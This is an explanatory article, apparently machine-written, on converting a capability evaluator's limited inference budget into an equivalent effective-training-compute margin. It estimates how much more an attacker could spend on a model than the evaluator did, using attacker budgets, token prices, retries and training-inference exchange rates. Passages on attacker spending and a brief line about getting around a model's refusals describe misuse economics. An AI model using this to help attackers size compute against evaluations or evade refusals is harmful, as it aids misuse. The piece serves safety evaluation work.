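# Converting an evaluator's inference-budget shortfall into an effective-compute margin, with uncertainty

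## Why state a shortfall in test budget as extra training compute?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. In AI safety, it is usually meant to find out whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. The evaluator, which may be a government institute, a research group or the developer itself, gives the model a series of tasks and limits how much computing it may use on each one. That limit is the inference budget, usually counted in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Evaluators run the test with an attacker in mind, a person or group who might misuse the model, and an attacker can use more computing than the evaluator did.

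The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a case where the token budget determined the result. AISI runs a suite of self-contained cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks, each of which would take a human expert around eight hours or more, but failed at least one attempt at the other. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved that task on every attempt too.

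Often nobody has run the larger test, so an evaluator who sees a model fail at 2.5 million tokens has to judge whether it would have succeeded at 50 million, the limit AISI used for its own tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. That article gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a risk threshold.

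Evaluators have reason to keep the limit low, because a large budget costs money on every task and every repeat. AISI also found that without its limit, the newest models succeed so often that their scores no longer differ enough to tell them apart. Evaluators therefore need to estimate how much a limited test missed, and one way is to convert the missing inference budget into an equivalent amount of extra training compute.

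### Training compute, inference compute and the units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to produce a model. Inference compute is the number the finished model uses each time it works on something. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a tenfold increase in training scale raises the cost of every later use, whereas a user can apply a thousand times the normal inference compute to one hard problem and the normal amount to everything else. An attacker with a single target is well placed to concentrate compute this way.

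Token use climbs quickly when a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts token use at thousands for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. These totals normally include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes.

Because the quantities span many powers of ten, the field describes them in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, and a factor of R is log10(R) OOM. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a factor of 20, or 1.30 OOM. Logarithms also fit AISI's finding that its success rates rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens per attempt, so that each doubling of the budget (0.30 OOM) adds about the same number of percentage points.

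Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A developer can improve a model by using more operations or by getting more out of each one, and effective compute puts both on a single scale so that models from different years can be compared. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts three times the compute combined with a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency as a ninefold "effective scaleup". In OOM the two contributions add, so two gains of about 0.48 make a total of about 0.95.

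Capability also needs a unit. A common one is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The token limit has to be stated because AISI's estimate for the current frontier rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

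### The three steps in symbols

The calculation starts from the budget ratio R, the attacker's inference budget divided by the evaluator's for the same model and the same task, and takes its logarithm:

r = log10(attacker's budget / evaluator's budget)

It then multiplies by an exchange rate s, the number of OOM of training compute that would give the same gain in performance as one extra OOM of inference compute. The product is the effective-compute margin:

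m = s × r

Finally it reads a capability off a scaling curve. Write E for the logarithm of the model's effective compute and C for the curve that gives measured capability as a function of E. Then:

projected capability = C(E + m)

Where the curve is close to a straight line, this is the measured capability plus b × m. The slope b is the gain in capability per OOM of effective compute.

With AISI's two budgets, r is 1.30. Ord suggests an exchange rate of 0.7 as a rule of thumb, within a range of 0.5 to 1 that he takes from earlier work. A rate of 0.7 gives a margin of 0.91 OOM, a factor of about eight. This pairing is only an illustration, because Ord's rule does not come from AISI's tasks. An attacker who gives today's model 50 million tokens should get about the performance that the evaluator, still using 2.5 million tokens, would measure from a model with eight times the effective compute.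 That larger model need not exist, since the comparison only expresses how far off the measurement is.

The scaling curve has to come from tests at the evaluator's own budget. If the newer models on the curve had received more tokens than the older ones, the slope b would already include part of the benefit of extra inference, and the projection would count that part twice.

### Why training compute is the common unit

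The same increase in tokens can produce very different gains in capability, so reporting that an attacker might spend 20 times as many tokens does not show how much more capable the model would become. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks at budgets far above the usual ones. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, with a spread of 11.0 points. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. The budget grew by 2.8 OOM, but every model had already reached its plateau, the region where more inference compute no longer raises the score.

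A margin in effective compute reflects this, since the exchange rate on HealthBench would be close to zero and the margin would shrink with it. The same results show that no single exchange rate works for every kind of task, so a margin's accuracy depends on how closely the task in question resembles the tasks used to estimate the rate.

Training compute has some practical advantages as a yardstick. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an analysis of compute limits in regulation, notes that it is easy to calculate, is a single number, and keeps its meaning while benchmarks go out of date. It also tracks capability. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found that models with more training compute scored higher on benchmarks at any given inference budget.

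Developers' safety policies already use the unit. Anthropic describes rates of progress in effective scaleup, and the first version of OpenAI's policy, as the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* summarised it, called for new dangerous-capability tests at least at every doubling of effective training compute. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy from a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, commits the developer to "develop scaling laws to forecast how much training compute" its models would need to exceed the policy's thresholds. A developer with such a forecast can set the margin directly against it. If the forecast puts a threshold 1.2 OOM of training away and the margin is 0.9 OOM, a well-funded attacker with the current model is already three quarters of the way there. (Both figures are illustrative.)

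Scaling curves also use this unit, and they are often easier to get than a high-budget run. An evaluator that has tested several generations of models at 2.5 million tokens already has most of a curve, but it may not know where each model falls on the horizontal axis. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that companies do not necessarily disclose or even track the exact compute they used in training. Where the curve is straight, the evaluator can start from the capability it measured, so it does not need the exact value of E for the model under test, though it does need reasonable estimates for the models that set the slope.

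McFadyen and colleagues share the concern about limited budgets, but they recommend reporting capability as a function of inference compute, without converting it into anything else. The AI researcher Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, proposes the same kind of curve, along with safety frameworks that allow for realistic high-compute use. If an evaluator can afford to measure the curve, it is better evidence than a projection. Ord worries that relying too heavily on his own formula could hide how much the benefit of inference depends on the task, and how the cost moves from the developer's training run to whoever uses the model. The shift in cost is a serious concern for estimates about attackers, because the margin assumes that the attacker can pay for the extra tokens.

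### METR's adjustment step

The idea of correcting a measured score before judging it goes back at least to March 2024, when METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with level L holding tasks of 4^L to 4^(L+1) minutes. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, sums the averages to get a total L, and converts it into a horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. In one of METR's examples, a model scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the five easiest levels and 0% on the rest, which gives a total of 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Current time horizons are calculated differently, at a fixed success rate such as 50% or 80%, but they similarly aim to give evaluators a continuous measure they can extrapolate.

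METR then asks what score would be acceptable for a given action, such as deploying the model or training a bigger one. The developer has to decide how much risk it will tolerate and how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. It also needs what METR calls an "adjustment", a way to estimate from the measured capability what the model might plausibly be able to do after further scaling or several more months of elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools and fine-tuning. The developer then compares the adjusted score with the threshold.

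METR gave few numbers for this. It pointed to rough estimates of how much elicitation adds and suggested that a similar method could give scaling laws for the horizon as a function of effective compute. It also offered a deliberately cautious rule: if the measured horizon was below one hour, substantial catastrophic risk seemed unlikely, even after a further fourfold scale-up. The rule therefore includes a fixed allowance of 0.6 OOM for training.

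The protocol also mentions inference budget in its list of future work. METR wanted to better predict how capability changes with training compute, inference budget and elicitation effort, and said this would take experiments to find the scaling laws. It treats these as separate modifications. The three-step estimate instead uses the training-compute curve to account for inference budget, a later approach that METR did not propose.

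The protocol sets the token budget at no less than twice the cost of the human labour a task needs. METR accepted that success at 20 times the human cost might still be concerning, but reported that agents generally did not make good use of much larger amounts of compute, which was a reason to leave the question for later. That was fair in early 2024 but no longer holds for cyber tasks, where AISI found that models released from November 2025 productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budgets.

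In companion guidelines from the same month, METR asked evaluators to declare that their safety margin was sufficient, meaning that projected capabilities with more elicitation, scale or time would not fall well short of the true ones. METR also wanted someone to check the declaration later against the performance agents actually reached. OpenAI's later rewrite of its framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, replies that the whole purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound, which a developer can get by adding a safety buffer to its results. An effective-compute margin is one way to size the part of that buffer that accounts for limited inference.

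### A method assembled from parts

As of October 2026, no evaluator appears to have published an assessment that carries out all three steps for a named model, though the parts exist separately. AISI has measured the same models at small and large token budgets. Ord's formula, which adds 0.7 times the OOM of inference to the OOM of pre-training, is effectively the conversion step. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a similar measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, as "straightforward, albeit imperfect". METR adjusts scores before comparing them with a threshold.

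Combining these results adds assumptions that none of the sources tested. An exchange rate from one set of models and benchmarks has to hold for another model on the attacker's kind of task, and the slope of a curve drawn through successive models has to describe what happens when a single model gets more tokens. AISI lists the underlying problem of estimating high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question and says it is developing methods for it.

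## How much more could an attacker spend than the evaluator did?

The budget ratio R has to compare two budgets for the same model, because models differ in how much progress they make per token. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design the physical layout of analogue circuits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task. GLM-5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. A ratio based only on these token counts would give GLM-5.3 an advantage of 0.49 OOM, even though it scored much lower. If an attacker is likely to use a different model from the one the evaluator tested, that model needs its own test and its own ratio.

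The two budgets must also count the same kinds of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads, reasons through and writes, but many published tests state their limits in output tokens, turns or hours. The team estimated that a 250-turn limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, comes to about 16 million total tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the usual limit is 64,000 tokens. An attacker with 50 million tokens would have about three times the usual budget on the first benchmark and nearly 800 times on the second.

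### Turning money into tokens

It is hard to guess how many tokens an attacker would use, but somewhat easier to guess how much money they have. The ratio then follows from four inputs:

R = (attacker's money / number of targets / price per token) / evaluator's tokens per task

In logarithms the inputs simply add and subtract:

r = log10(money) − log10(targets) − log10(price) − log10(evaluator's tokens)

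A tenfold error in any input moves r by one OOM. The evaluator knows the last input exactly and can look up prices, so most of the uncertainty comes from the attacker's budget and the number of targets. A criminal who attacks a thousand small firms can spend only a thousandth as much on each as a spy with the same budget can spend on a single ministry.

An attacker's budget depends on who the attacker is. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which is about protecting AI developers' secrets, matches its security levels to five levels of adversary operational capacity. An evaluator could use a similar scale and calculate the ratio of attacker to evaluator spending at each level, which would be more informative than a single ratio for an average attacker.

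An attacker may spend some of the money on improving the agent instead of running it for longer. According to Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk*, an adversary with eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, costing about $36, could use relatively simple methods to raise an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by over 40%. This spending belongs in an estimate of elicitation, and an evaluator who also includes it in r counts it twice.

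### What evaluators have spent

Evaluators work under tight budgets, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that sharply rising compute costs are making them tighter. The limits below come from AISI, METR's 2024 protocol, and Irregular, a security company that ran parallel tests with AISI.

| Evaluator and tasks | Limit per attempt | Attempts per task | Reported cost per attempt |
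|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, easier cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 10, later 5 | not reported |
| AISI, harder cyber tasks | 50 million tokens | 5 | about $10 on average, below $60 at most |
| AISI, simulated networks | 100 million tokens | 5 to 10 | not reported |
| Irregular, cyber tasks | 1,000 turns | not reported | under $1 to nearly $100 |
| METR, 2024 protocol | at least twice the cost of human labour | repeat until the result is clear | depends on the task |

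AISI's attempt counts come from its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which also describes the simulated networks. AISI reports that its 50-million-token runs cost $10 on average. At that price, running 71 tasks five times each, as McFadyen and colleagues did, would cost about $3,550 per model.

The $10 figure also gives a rough price per token. Dividing it by the limit of 50 million tokens gives $0.20 per million, which is a lower bound because runs that succeed early stop before the limit, so the average run used fewer tokens. If the most expensive run used all 50 million, its tokens cost a little under $1.20 per million. The price for a long run is probably between the two, so a calculation at $0.20 gives the highest plausible estimate of how many tokens an attacker could buy.

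METR's rule sets the limit in money and raises it for longer tasks. If a task takes a person eight hours at an illustrative $100 an hour, twice the labour cost is $1,600. At the prices above, that buys between 1.3 and 8 billion tokens, at least 27 times AISI's 50 million. METR did not expect evaluators to spend this much on every task, and its protocol lets them stop before reaching the limit on hard tasks where the model is obviously unlikely to succeed. Still, an evaluator who followed the rule today would leave a much smaller shortfall than one with a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens, at least on long tasks.

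### Cached tokens and list prices

An agent that takes hundreds of steps sends its earlier work back to the model at each step, so most of the input tokens in a long run are repeated text. Providers can cache the results of processing that text and charge much less to reuse them. Pricing all of an agent's input at the list price for new tokens can therefore greatly overstate the cost of a run.

At illustrative prices of $5 per million new input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a run with 95% cached, 4% new input and 1% output tokens has an average price of about $0.93 per million. An analyst who used the $5 input price for every token would estimate less than a fifth of the tokens the attacker could buy, and would underestimate r by 0.73 OOM.

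METR tells evaluators to assume simple efficiency measures such as caching when estimating the cost of a run, even for a stolen and modified model, unless there is a specific reason caching would not work. That assumption seems right for attackers too, but the savings are not guaranteed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested security agents under dollar limits and sent each open-weight model's work mainly to one provider to make the best use of caching, yet the share of tokens that missed the cache still varied from run to run.

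If spending limits are in dollars and the attacker and the evaluator pay the same prices, the price cancels out of the ratio. In those experiments, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of a set of hacking challenges with up to $0.80 per challenge and 86.4% with up to $2.10. The second budget is 2.6 times the first, or 0.42 OOM larger.

Spending more doesn't help an attacker if the model refuses to do the work. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 90.6% of attempts, and Claude Fable 5 refused all 117. A ratio for such a model assumes that the attacker can get around its refusals or has the weights.

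### Attempts, campaigns and a single success

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic researchers used the model to look for unknown security flaws. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total, and the run that found the most critical flaw cost under $50. They point out that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed. AISI reports a smaller gap between the cost of success and the total cost in one of its own projects, where one model found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens and the whole project used under £1,000.

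An attacker has to pay for failed runs too, so the formula should use the cost of the whole campaign against a target. That cost depends on what counts as the target. Anthropic's researchers asked each agent to concentrate on a different file. They spent up to $20,000 looking for a serious flaw anywhere in OpenBSD, but only about $20 on any one file. The first figure is 2,000 times the average cost of AISI's 50-million-token run, and the second is twice that average. These ratios compare dollars, and the two groups may have paid different prices per token. The target should resemble the evaluator's test, and AISI's short cyber tasks are closer to the single file because each presents one small, self-contained problem.

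A second mismatch is that evaluators report an average over repeated attempts, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.3, ten attempts give a 97% chance. An average of 30% and a near-certain success can therefore describe the same model.

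METR preferred the average because whether a model succeeds at least once varies a lot between repeats of the same test, and a developer could rerun the test until it got the result it wanted. Many of METR's tasks were also routine steps, and a dangerous agent would have to chain dozens of them together, so a 10% success rate on each would be too low. For a task where one success is enough, METR suggested giving the agent ten times the token budget and letting it choose between parallel attempts, retries and one long run. Real attackers may also be unable to retry freely, because real networks may have active defenders who respond to alerts. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alerts.

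The formula requires the success rate on the particular task, and using a suite average instead can mislead badly. Suppose a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens, as in AISI's example. If it has a 5% chance of solving every task, 25 attempts give it a 72% chance of solving each one. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, it still solves only 5% of the tasks after 25 attempts.

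Retries also create the easiest mistake to make with the ratio, which is to count them twice. In AISI's example, a single run at 50 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time. An analyst could take that 30%, assume the attacker tries 25 times, and arrive at a success rate above 99.9%. But 25 attempts at 50 million tokens is 1.25 billion tokens, 625 times the evaluator's 2 million, and the analyst started with an attacker who had only 25 times as much. To avoid this, split r into two parts that add up to the total:

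r = log10(attacker's tokens per attempt / evaluator's tokens per attempt) + log10(number of attempts)

Exchange rates from experiments with longer single runs apply only to the first part. The second part requires either the success formula or an exchange rate measured on repeated attempts.

How an attacker would divide the money between long and short runs depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues took each benchmark's maximum total budget and compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 0.417 to 0.606 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 0.625 to 0.653 on FrontierMath, where the three newest models did worse with the split. On the software engineering tasks, ten short runs overtook the long one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down*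 (2026) reports agent experiments with 100,000 to 100 million tokens, which also showed a point beyond which extra tokens helped more in independent sessions than in a longer one. That point varied by system and task.

A sensible attacker would lengthen each attempt up to roughly that point and then pay for more attempts. One way to find that point is Irregular's measure of cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). In the tests by AISI and Irregular, cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose once the extra tokens mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong.

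### How many tokens does a task need?

A ratio of 20 means little if even the larger budget is too small for the task, or if the smaller one was already enough. AISI's work on token use and human time helps to judge this. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and compared the fewest tokens with which any tested model had solved each one with the time a skilled person would need. The relation follows a power law:

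tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

At an exponent of 1.0, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about five times as many. AISI also gives rounded figures, which imply steeper growth. They go from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, which is closer to a thousandfold increase, while an exponent of 1.0 would mean a 60-fold increase. I would not rely on either the exponents or the rounded figures alone.

 

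*Think Fast* (2026) supports a slope above 1. Among the frontier models it covers, a tenfold longer time horizon went with a reasoning-token horizon about 15 times as long, an exponent of about 1.2. That count leaves out the text an agent reads, so it is not quite the same quantity.

Scaling the relation from one measured point gives a rough check on a budget. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For exponents between 0.7 and 1.2, scaling from that point suggests that 2.5 million tokens are enough for tasks of between 35 minutes and two and a half hours, and 50 million for tasks of 31 to 41 hours. On this estimate, a model that fails an eight-hour task at 2.5 million tokens may have run out of tokens, while a failure at 50 million is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

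However, GPT-5.5 has already contradicted this estimate by succeeding on tasks of eight hours or more with 2.5 million tokens. AISI says the minimum may change as models improve. The relation is also weak for individual tasks of similar length. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), an analysis of 500 software tasks, the correlation between human-rated difficulty and tokens used was only 0.32 (Kendall's tau, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. An evaluator can use the relation to detect a budget that is ten times too small, but it is too imprecise to determine whether a budget is off by a factor of two.

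### Two attackers

An attacker with $1,000 and 100 targets can spend $10 on each target. At $0.20 per million tokens, that buys 50 million tokens. If the evaluator used 2.5 million, R is 20 and r is 1.30. This is a very modest attacker, and the evaluator's attempt would have cost about $0.50 at the same price. AISI has run the 50-million-token budget, so measurements exist for this part of the range.

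At the same price, an attacker with $10,000 to spend on a single target could buy 50 billion tokens, making R 20,000 and r 4.30. Even at $1.20 per million tokens, r would be 3.52. Both values are far outside the range over which anyone has measured an exchange rate. AISI's cyber tests and the experiments in *When Agents Slow Down* go up to around 100 million tokens, and the largest run AISI mentions, in which a model rebuilt existing software from scratch, used up to 1 billion. With an exponent of 1.0, the token-to-time relation would equate 50 billion tokens with about 17 years of one person's work, which mostly shows how far the relation has been extrapolated.

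The second attacker probably wouldn't spend the money on one run. A thousand attempts at 50 million tokens each would use the same 50 billion tokens and would resemble Anthropic's campaign on OpenBSD. That splits the 4.30 OOM into 1.30 for longer attempts and 3.00 for more of them. Only the 1.30 should go through an exchange rate for longer runs. The other 3.00 may matter a great deal, but its effect depends on whether the attempts fail for independent reasons, and on any task, extra tokens eventually stop helping.

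### Stating the ratio as a range, with a date

Because nobody knows the attacker's budget exactly, it is better to give r as a distribution. A convenient choice is a lognormal for R, which means that r follows a normal distribution. With a median R of 20 and a standard deviation of 0.4 OOM, the 90% range for r is:

1.30 ± 1.645 × 0.4, or 0.64 to 1.96

In terms of R, that range is about 4 to about 90. The long upper tail pulls the mean of R up to about 31, well above the median, so any reported average should be labelled as one or the other.

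The 0.4 combines uncertainty in the price and in the attacker's spending. If $0.20 to $1.20 per million tokens is a 90% range for the price, its midpoint on a log scale is about $0.49 and its standard deviation is 0.24 OOM. If the attacker's median spending per target is $25, known to within a factor of about 3.4 either way, its standard deviation is 0.32 OOM. Treating the two as independent gives a combined standard deviation of √(0.24² + 0.32²) = 0.40 OOM. The evaluator's limit adds no uncertainty because it is known. All of these inputs are illustrative except the two prices, which come from AISI's costs.

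A single lognormal suits one kind of attacker. Mixing the two attackers above into one distribution would give a median that describes neither, so it is clearer to give each its own r. The uncertainty in the margin then includes both the spread in r and the uncertainty in the exchange rate.

The ratio also needs a date because, as AISI points out, falling token prices put larger budgets within reach. Halving the price adds 0.30 to r for an attacker with the same money. If prices fell tenfold and the evaluator kept the same token limit, r would rise from 1.30 to 2.30. Raising the evaluator's limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would lower r by 1.30. A usable statement of the ratio might be "r = 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.40, for a named model in October 2026, assuming $25 per target at $0.49 per million tokens, against a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt."

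## How much training compute is extra inference compute worth?

The margin depends as much on the exchange rate s as on the budget ratio r. With r at 1.30, a rate of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.65 OOM and a rate of 1 gives 1.30 OOM, a 4.5-fold difference in effective compute.

Researchers have estimated s from board games, programming and science questions, and most estimates fall between 0.5 and 1. This agreement is partly coincidental, because some studies count tokens and others FLOP, and some follow a single model while others compare two.

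### Reading the rate off a curve of equal performance

Models can be plotted on a chart with training compute on one axis and inference compute per task on the other, both in OOM. Each point is a model with a certain amount of training, running on a certain inference budget, and the points with the same score form a curve of equal performance. The curve slopes downwards because a model with less training needs more inference to reach the same score. If a model with 1 OOM less training needs 1.5 OOM more inference to reach the same score, each OOM of inference is worth 1/1.5 = 0.67 OOM of training.

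The same number comes from two slopes:

s = (score gain per OOM of inference) / (score gain per OOM of training)

If a model gets slightly more inference compute, its score rises, and removing some training compute can bring the score back to where it was. The training compute removed per unit of inference compute added equals the score gain per unit of inference compute divided by the score gain per unit of training compute.

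Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rises by around 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute above 10^24 FLOP. This is the training slope. If using ten times as many inference tokens added 9 points to a model's score (an illustrative figure), s would be 9/12, or 0.75. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models barely beat random guessing, so the training slope is close to zero and s is not meaningful. A usable rate requires a benchmark on which both kinds of compute raise the score.

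Researchers often fit the two slopes separately. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out the usual method. For training, they first fit the model's loss (its error in predicting text) as a power law in FLOP, then fit an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score. For repeated attempts, they fit

−log(pass@k) ≈ u × k^(−v)

where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and u and v are constants. Both fits belong to one benchmark, so a rate built from them does too.

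Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, put training and repeated attempts into a single equation and fitted it to 106 small models, none with more than about 900 million parameters:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. The other letters are constants, and E is not the effective compute of earlier sections. The last term shows how the exchange rate changes as k grows. If γ were 0.3 (again illustrative), each further tenfold increase in attempts would lower the loss by half as much as the one before. A rate of 0.8 for the first tenfold increase would fall to about 0.4 for the second and 0.2 for the third, averaging 0.47 over the three. An evaluator who measured the rate over the first tenfold increase and applied it to all three would overstate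 the margin by about 70%.

A published rate should therefore come with the range of inference compute over which it was measured. Economists at Epoch AI call the inverse of s a local elasticity, meaning that it describes the tradeoff near a particular point and may differ elsewhere.

### Jones and the game of Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives an early measurement of the tradeoff between training and inference compute. Jones trained agents of many sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The agents used AlphaZero, which trains a neural network through self-play. During a game, an AlphaZero agent searches a tree of possible moves and runs its network once for each position, or node, that it examines. It can therefore use more compute at test time by searching more nodes.

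Jones found that a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute, until the search had shrunk to a single node. A factor of 15 is 1.18 OOM, so s is 1/1.18, or 0.85. Each OOM of training added about 500 points of Elo, the chess rating scale. With s at 0.85, an OOM of search would add about 425 points.

Jones's trade-off curve follows the best agent available at each combination of budgets. Moving along it changes the network as well as the depth of search, but an attacker with one finished model cannot change the network. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) isolates the effect of test-time search by plotting the strength of a single Jones agent, which always searched 64 nodes during training, against the number of nodes it searched at test time. Each node used about 4.12 million FLOP, so searching ten times as many nodes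 took ten times the FLOP. An analyst can therefore measure extra search in either nodes or FLOP for one fixed model, but the choice matters when comparing models of different sizes.

### Villalobos and Atkinson's four regimes

The most cited estimates come from Epoch AI. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined five techniques in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. Two reduce the compute needed for each run of the model: training a smaller model on more data, and pruning, which removes the least important connections from a network. The other three use more compute per question: tree search, repeated sampling (generating many answers and keeping the best) and chain of thought (having the model write out its reasoning). They found too little data on chain of thought to draw a tradeoff curve.

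For each of the other four, they fitted a formula to published results, drew curves of equal performance and marked a "span of efficient exchange". Within this span, an extra OOM of either kind of compute replaces more than a sixth of an OOM of the other. A single rate for the whole span is an average, and near the high-inference end another OOM of inference may be worth as little as a sixth of an OOM of training.

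They summarised the results as four regimes. Dividing the training compute by the inference compute, with the extremes of each range, gives s:

| Change in inference | Change in training at equal performance | Where they expect it | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 OOM more | about 1 OOM less | most language tasks that need no specific facts or very concrete skills | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 to 3 OOM more | about 2 OOM less | tasks with step-by-step reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 0.67 to 1 |
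| 5 to 6 OOM more | 3 to 4 OOM less | tasks with answers that are cheap to check and many parallel attempts | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| about 1 OOM less | 1 to 2 OOM more | most tasks | 1 to 2 |

The last row does not apply to this calculation. It rests on pruning and on training smaller models for longer, which reduce the compute needed per token, and it does not describe what happens when a model gets fewer tokens. An evaluator who has cut the inference budget could mistake it for the right row and would then get a much larger margin.

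The row with 5 to 6 OOM is relevant to an attacker who makes thousands of attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson saw this regime only in coding problems and formal mathematical proofs, though they name hacking as another task where it might apply. They had little confidence in it. The coding result came from extrapolating a fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and on an easier mathematics benchmark the gains from more samples eventually fell to zero. When checking was expensive and the model could submit only ten of its programs, 1.45 OOM of inference replaced 1 OOM of training, a rate of 0.69 OOM of training per OOM of inference, and more samples beyond that did not help.

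The rate can also change within one task. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiments and modelled the agents' strength as

Elo = constant + S(log C) + S(log M)

with C the training compute, M the number of search nodes and S an S-shaped curve, fitted separately for each. The exchange rate at any point is the steepness of the search curve divided by the steepness of the training curve, and both change along the way. For weak agents, a little over 1.6 OOM of search replaced 1 OOM of training, so s was about 0.6. For strong agents, 1.1 OOM of search replaced 1.6 OOM of training, so s was about 1.5. As agents approached perfect play the trade-off disappeared.

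An evaluator may already have used part of the span. In Hex, the combined effect of two techniques was close to the sum of their separate effects, but Villalobos and Atkinson expect most combinations to give less. They doubt that tree search and repeated sampling would combine well, because both query the model repeatedly. If the evaluator's agent already makes several attempts and picks the best, a rate from single-attempt tests will probably overstate the gain from more attempts.

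### The baseline trap

Villalobos and Atkinson give two figures for how much extra inference compute replaces 1 OOM of training compute. Both appear in a caption about AlphaCode, a system that writes programs by generating many candidates. In the first, a model saves 1 OOM of training compute by using 1.5 OOM more inference compute. In the second, a small model uses 3 OOM more inference compute to match a model with 1 OOM more training compute. Dividing the training OOM saved by the inference OOM added gives s = 0.67 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

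The 1.5 OOM increase is relative to the larger model's inference compute on a normal run, while the 3 OOM increase is relative to the small model's own. The small model uses less compute on a normal run, so it needs a larger increase to reach the same total.

That explains the direction of the gap but not all of its size. Villalobos and Atkinson observe that the compute for one inference is close to the square root of the training compute. A model with 1 OOM more training would then use 0.5 OOM more compute per run, which raises the 1.5 to 2.0 and gives a rate of 0.5. Even if compute per run rose in proportion to training compute, the total would be 2.5 and the rate 0.4. The caption doesn't explain the rest of the gap and calls its examples illustrative, so 0.33 is probably too low.

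For the three-step estimate, r compares two token budgets on the same model, and the scaling curve keeps the token budget at the evaluator's level. The hypothetical larger model gets the same 2.5 million tokens as the model under test but uses more FLOP per token, so the rate has to compare token counts. Many published rates instead compare the total FLOP of a small model and a larger one, which understates how many more tokens the small model used.

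Roberts and colleagues calculate that one pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP, so k passes take about 2Nk. A budget of 2 billion FLOP is enough for one pass through a billion-parameter model or 100 passes through a 10-million-parameter model, so the smaller model can produce 100 times as many samples.

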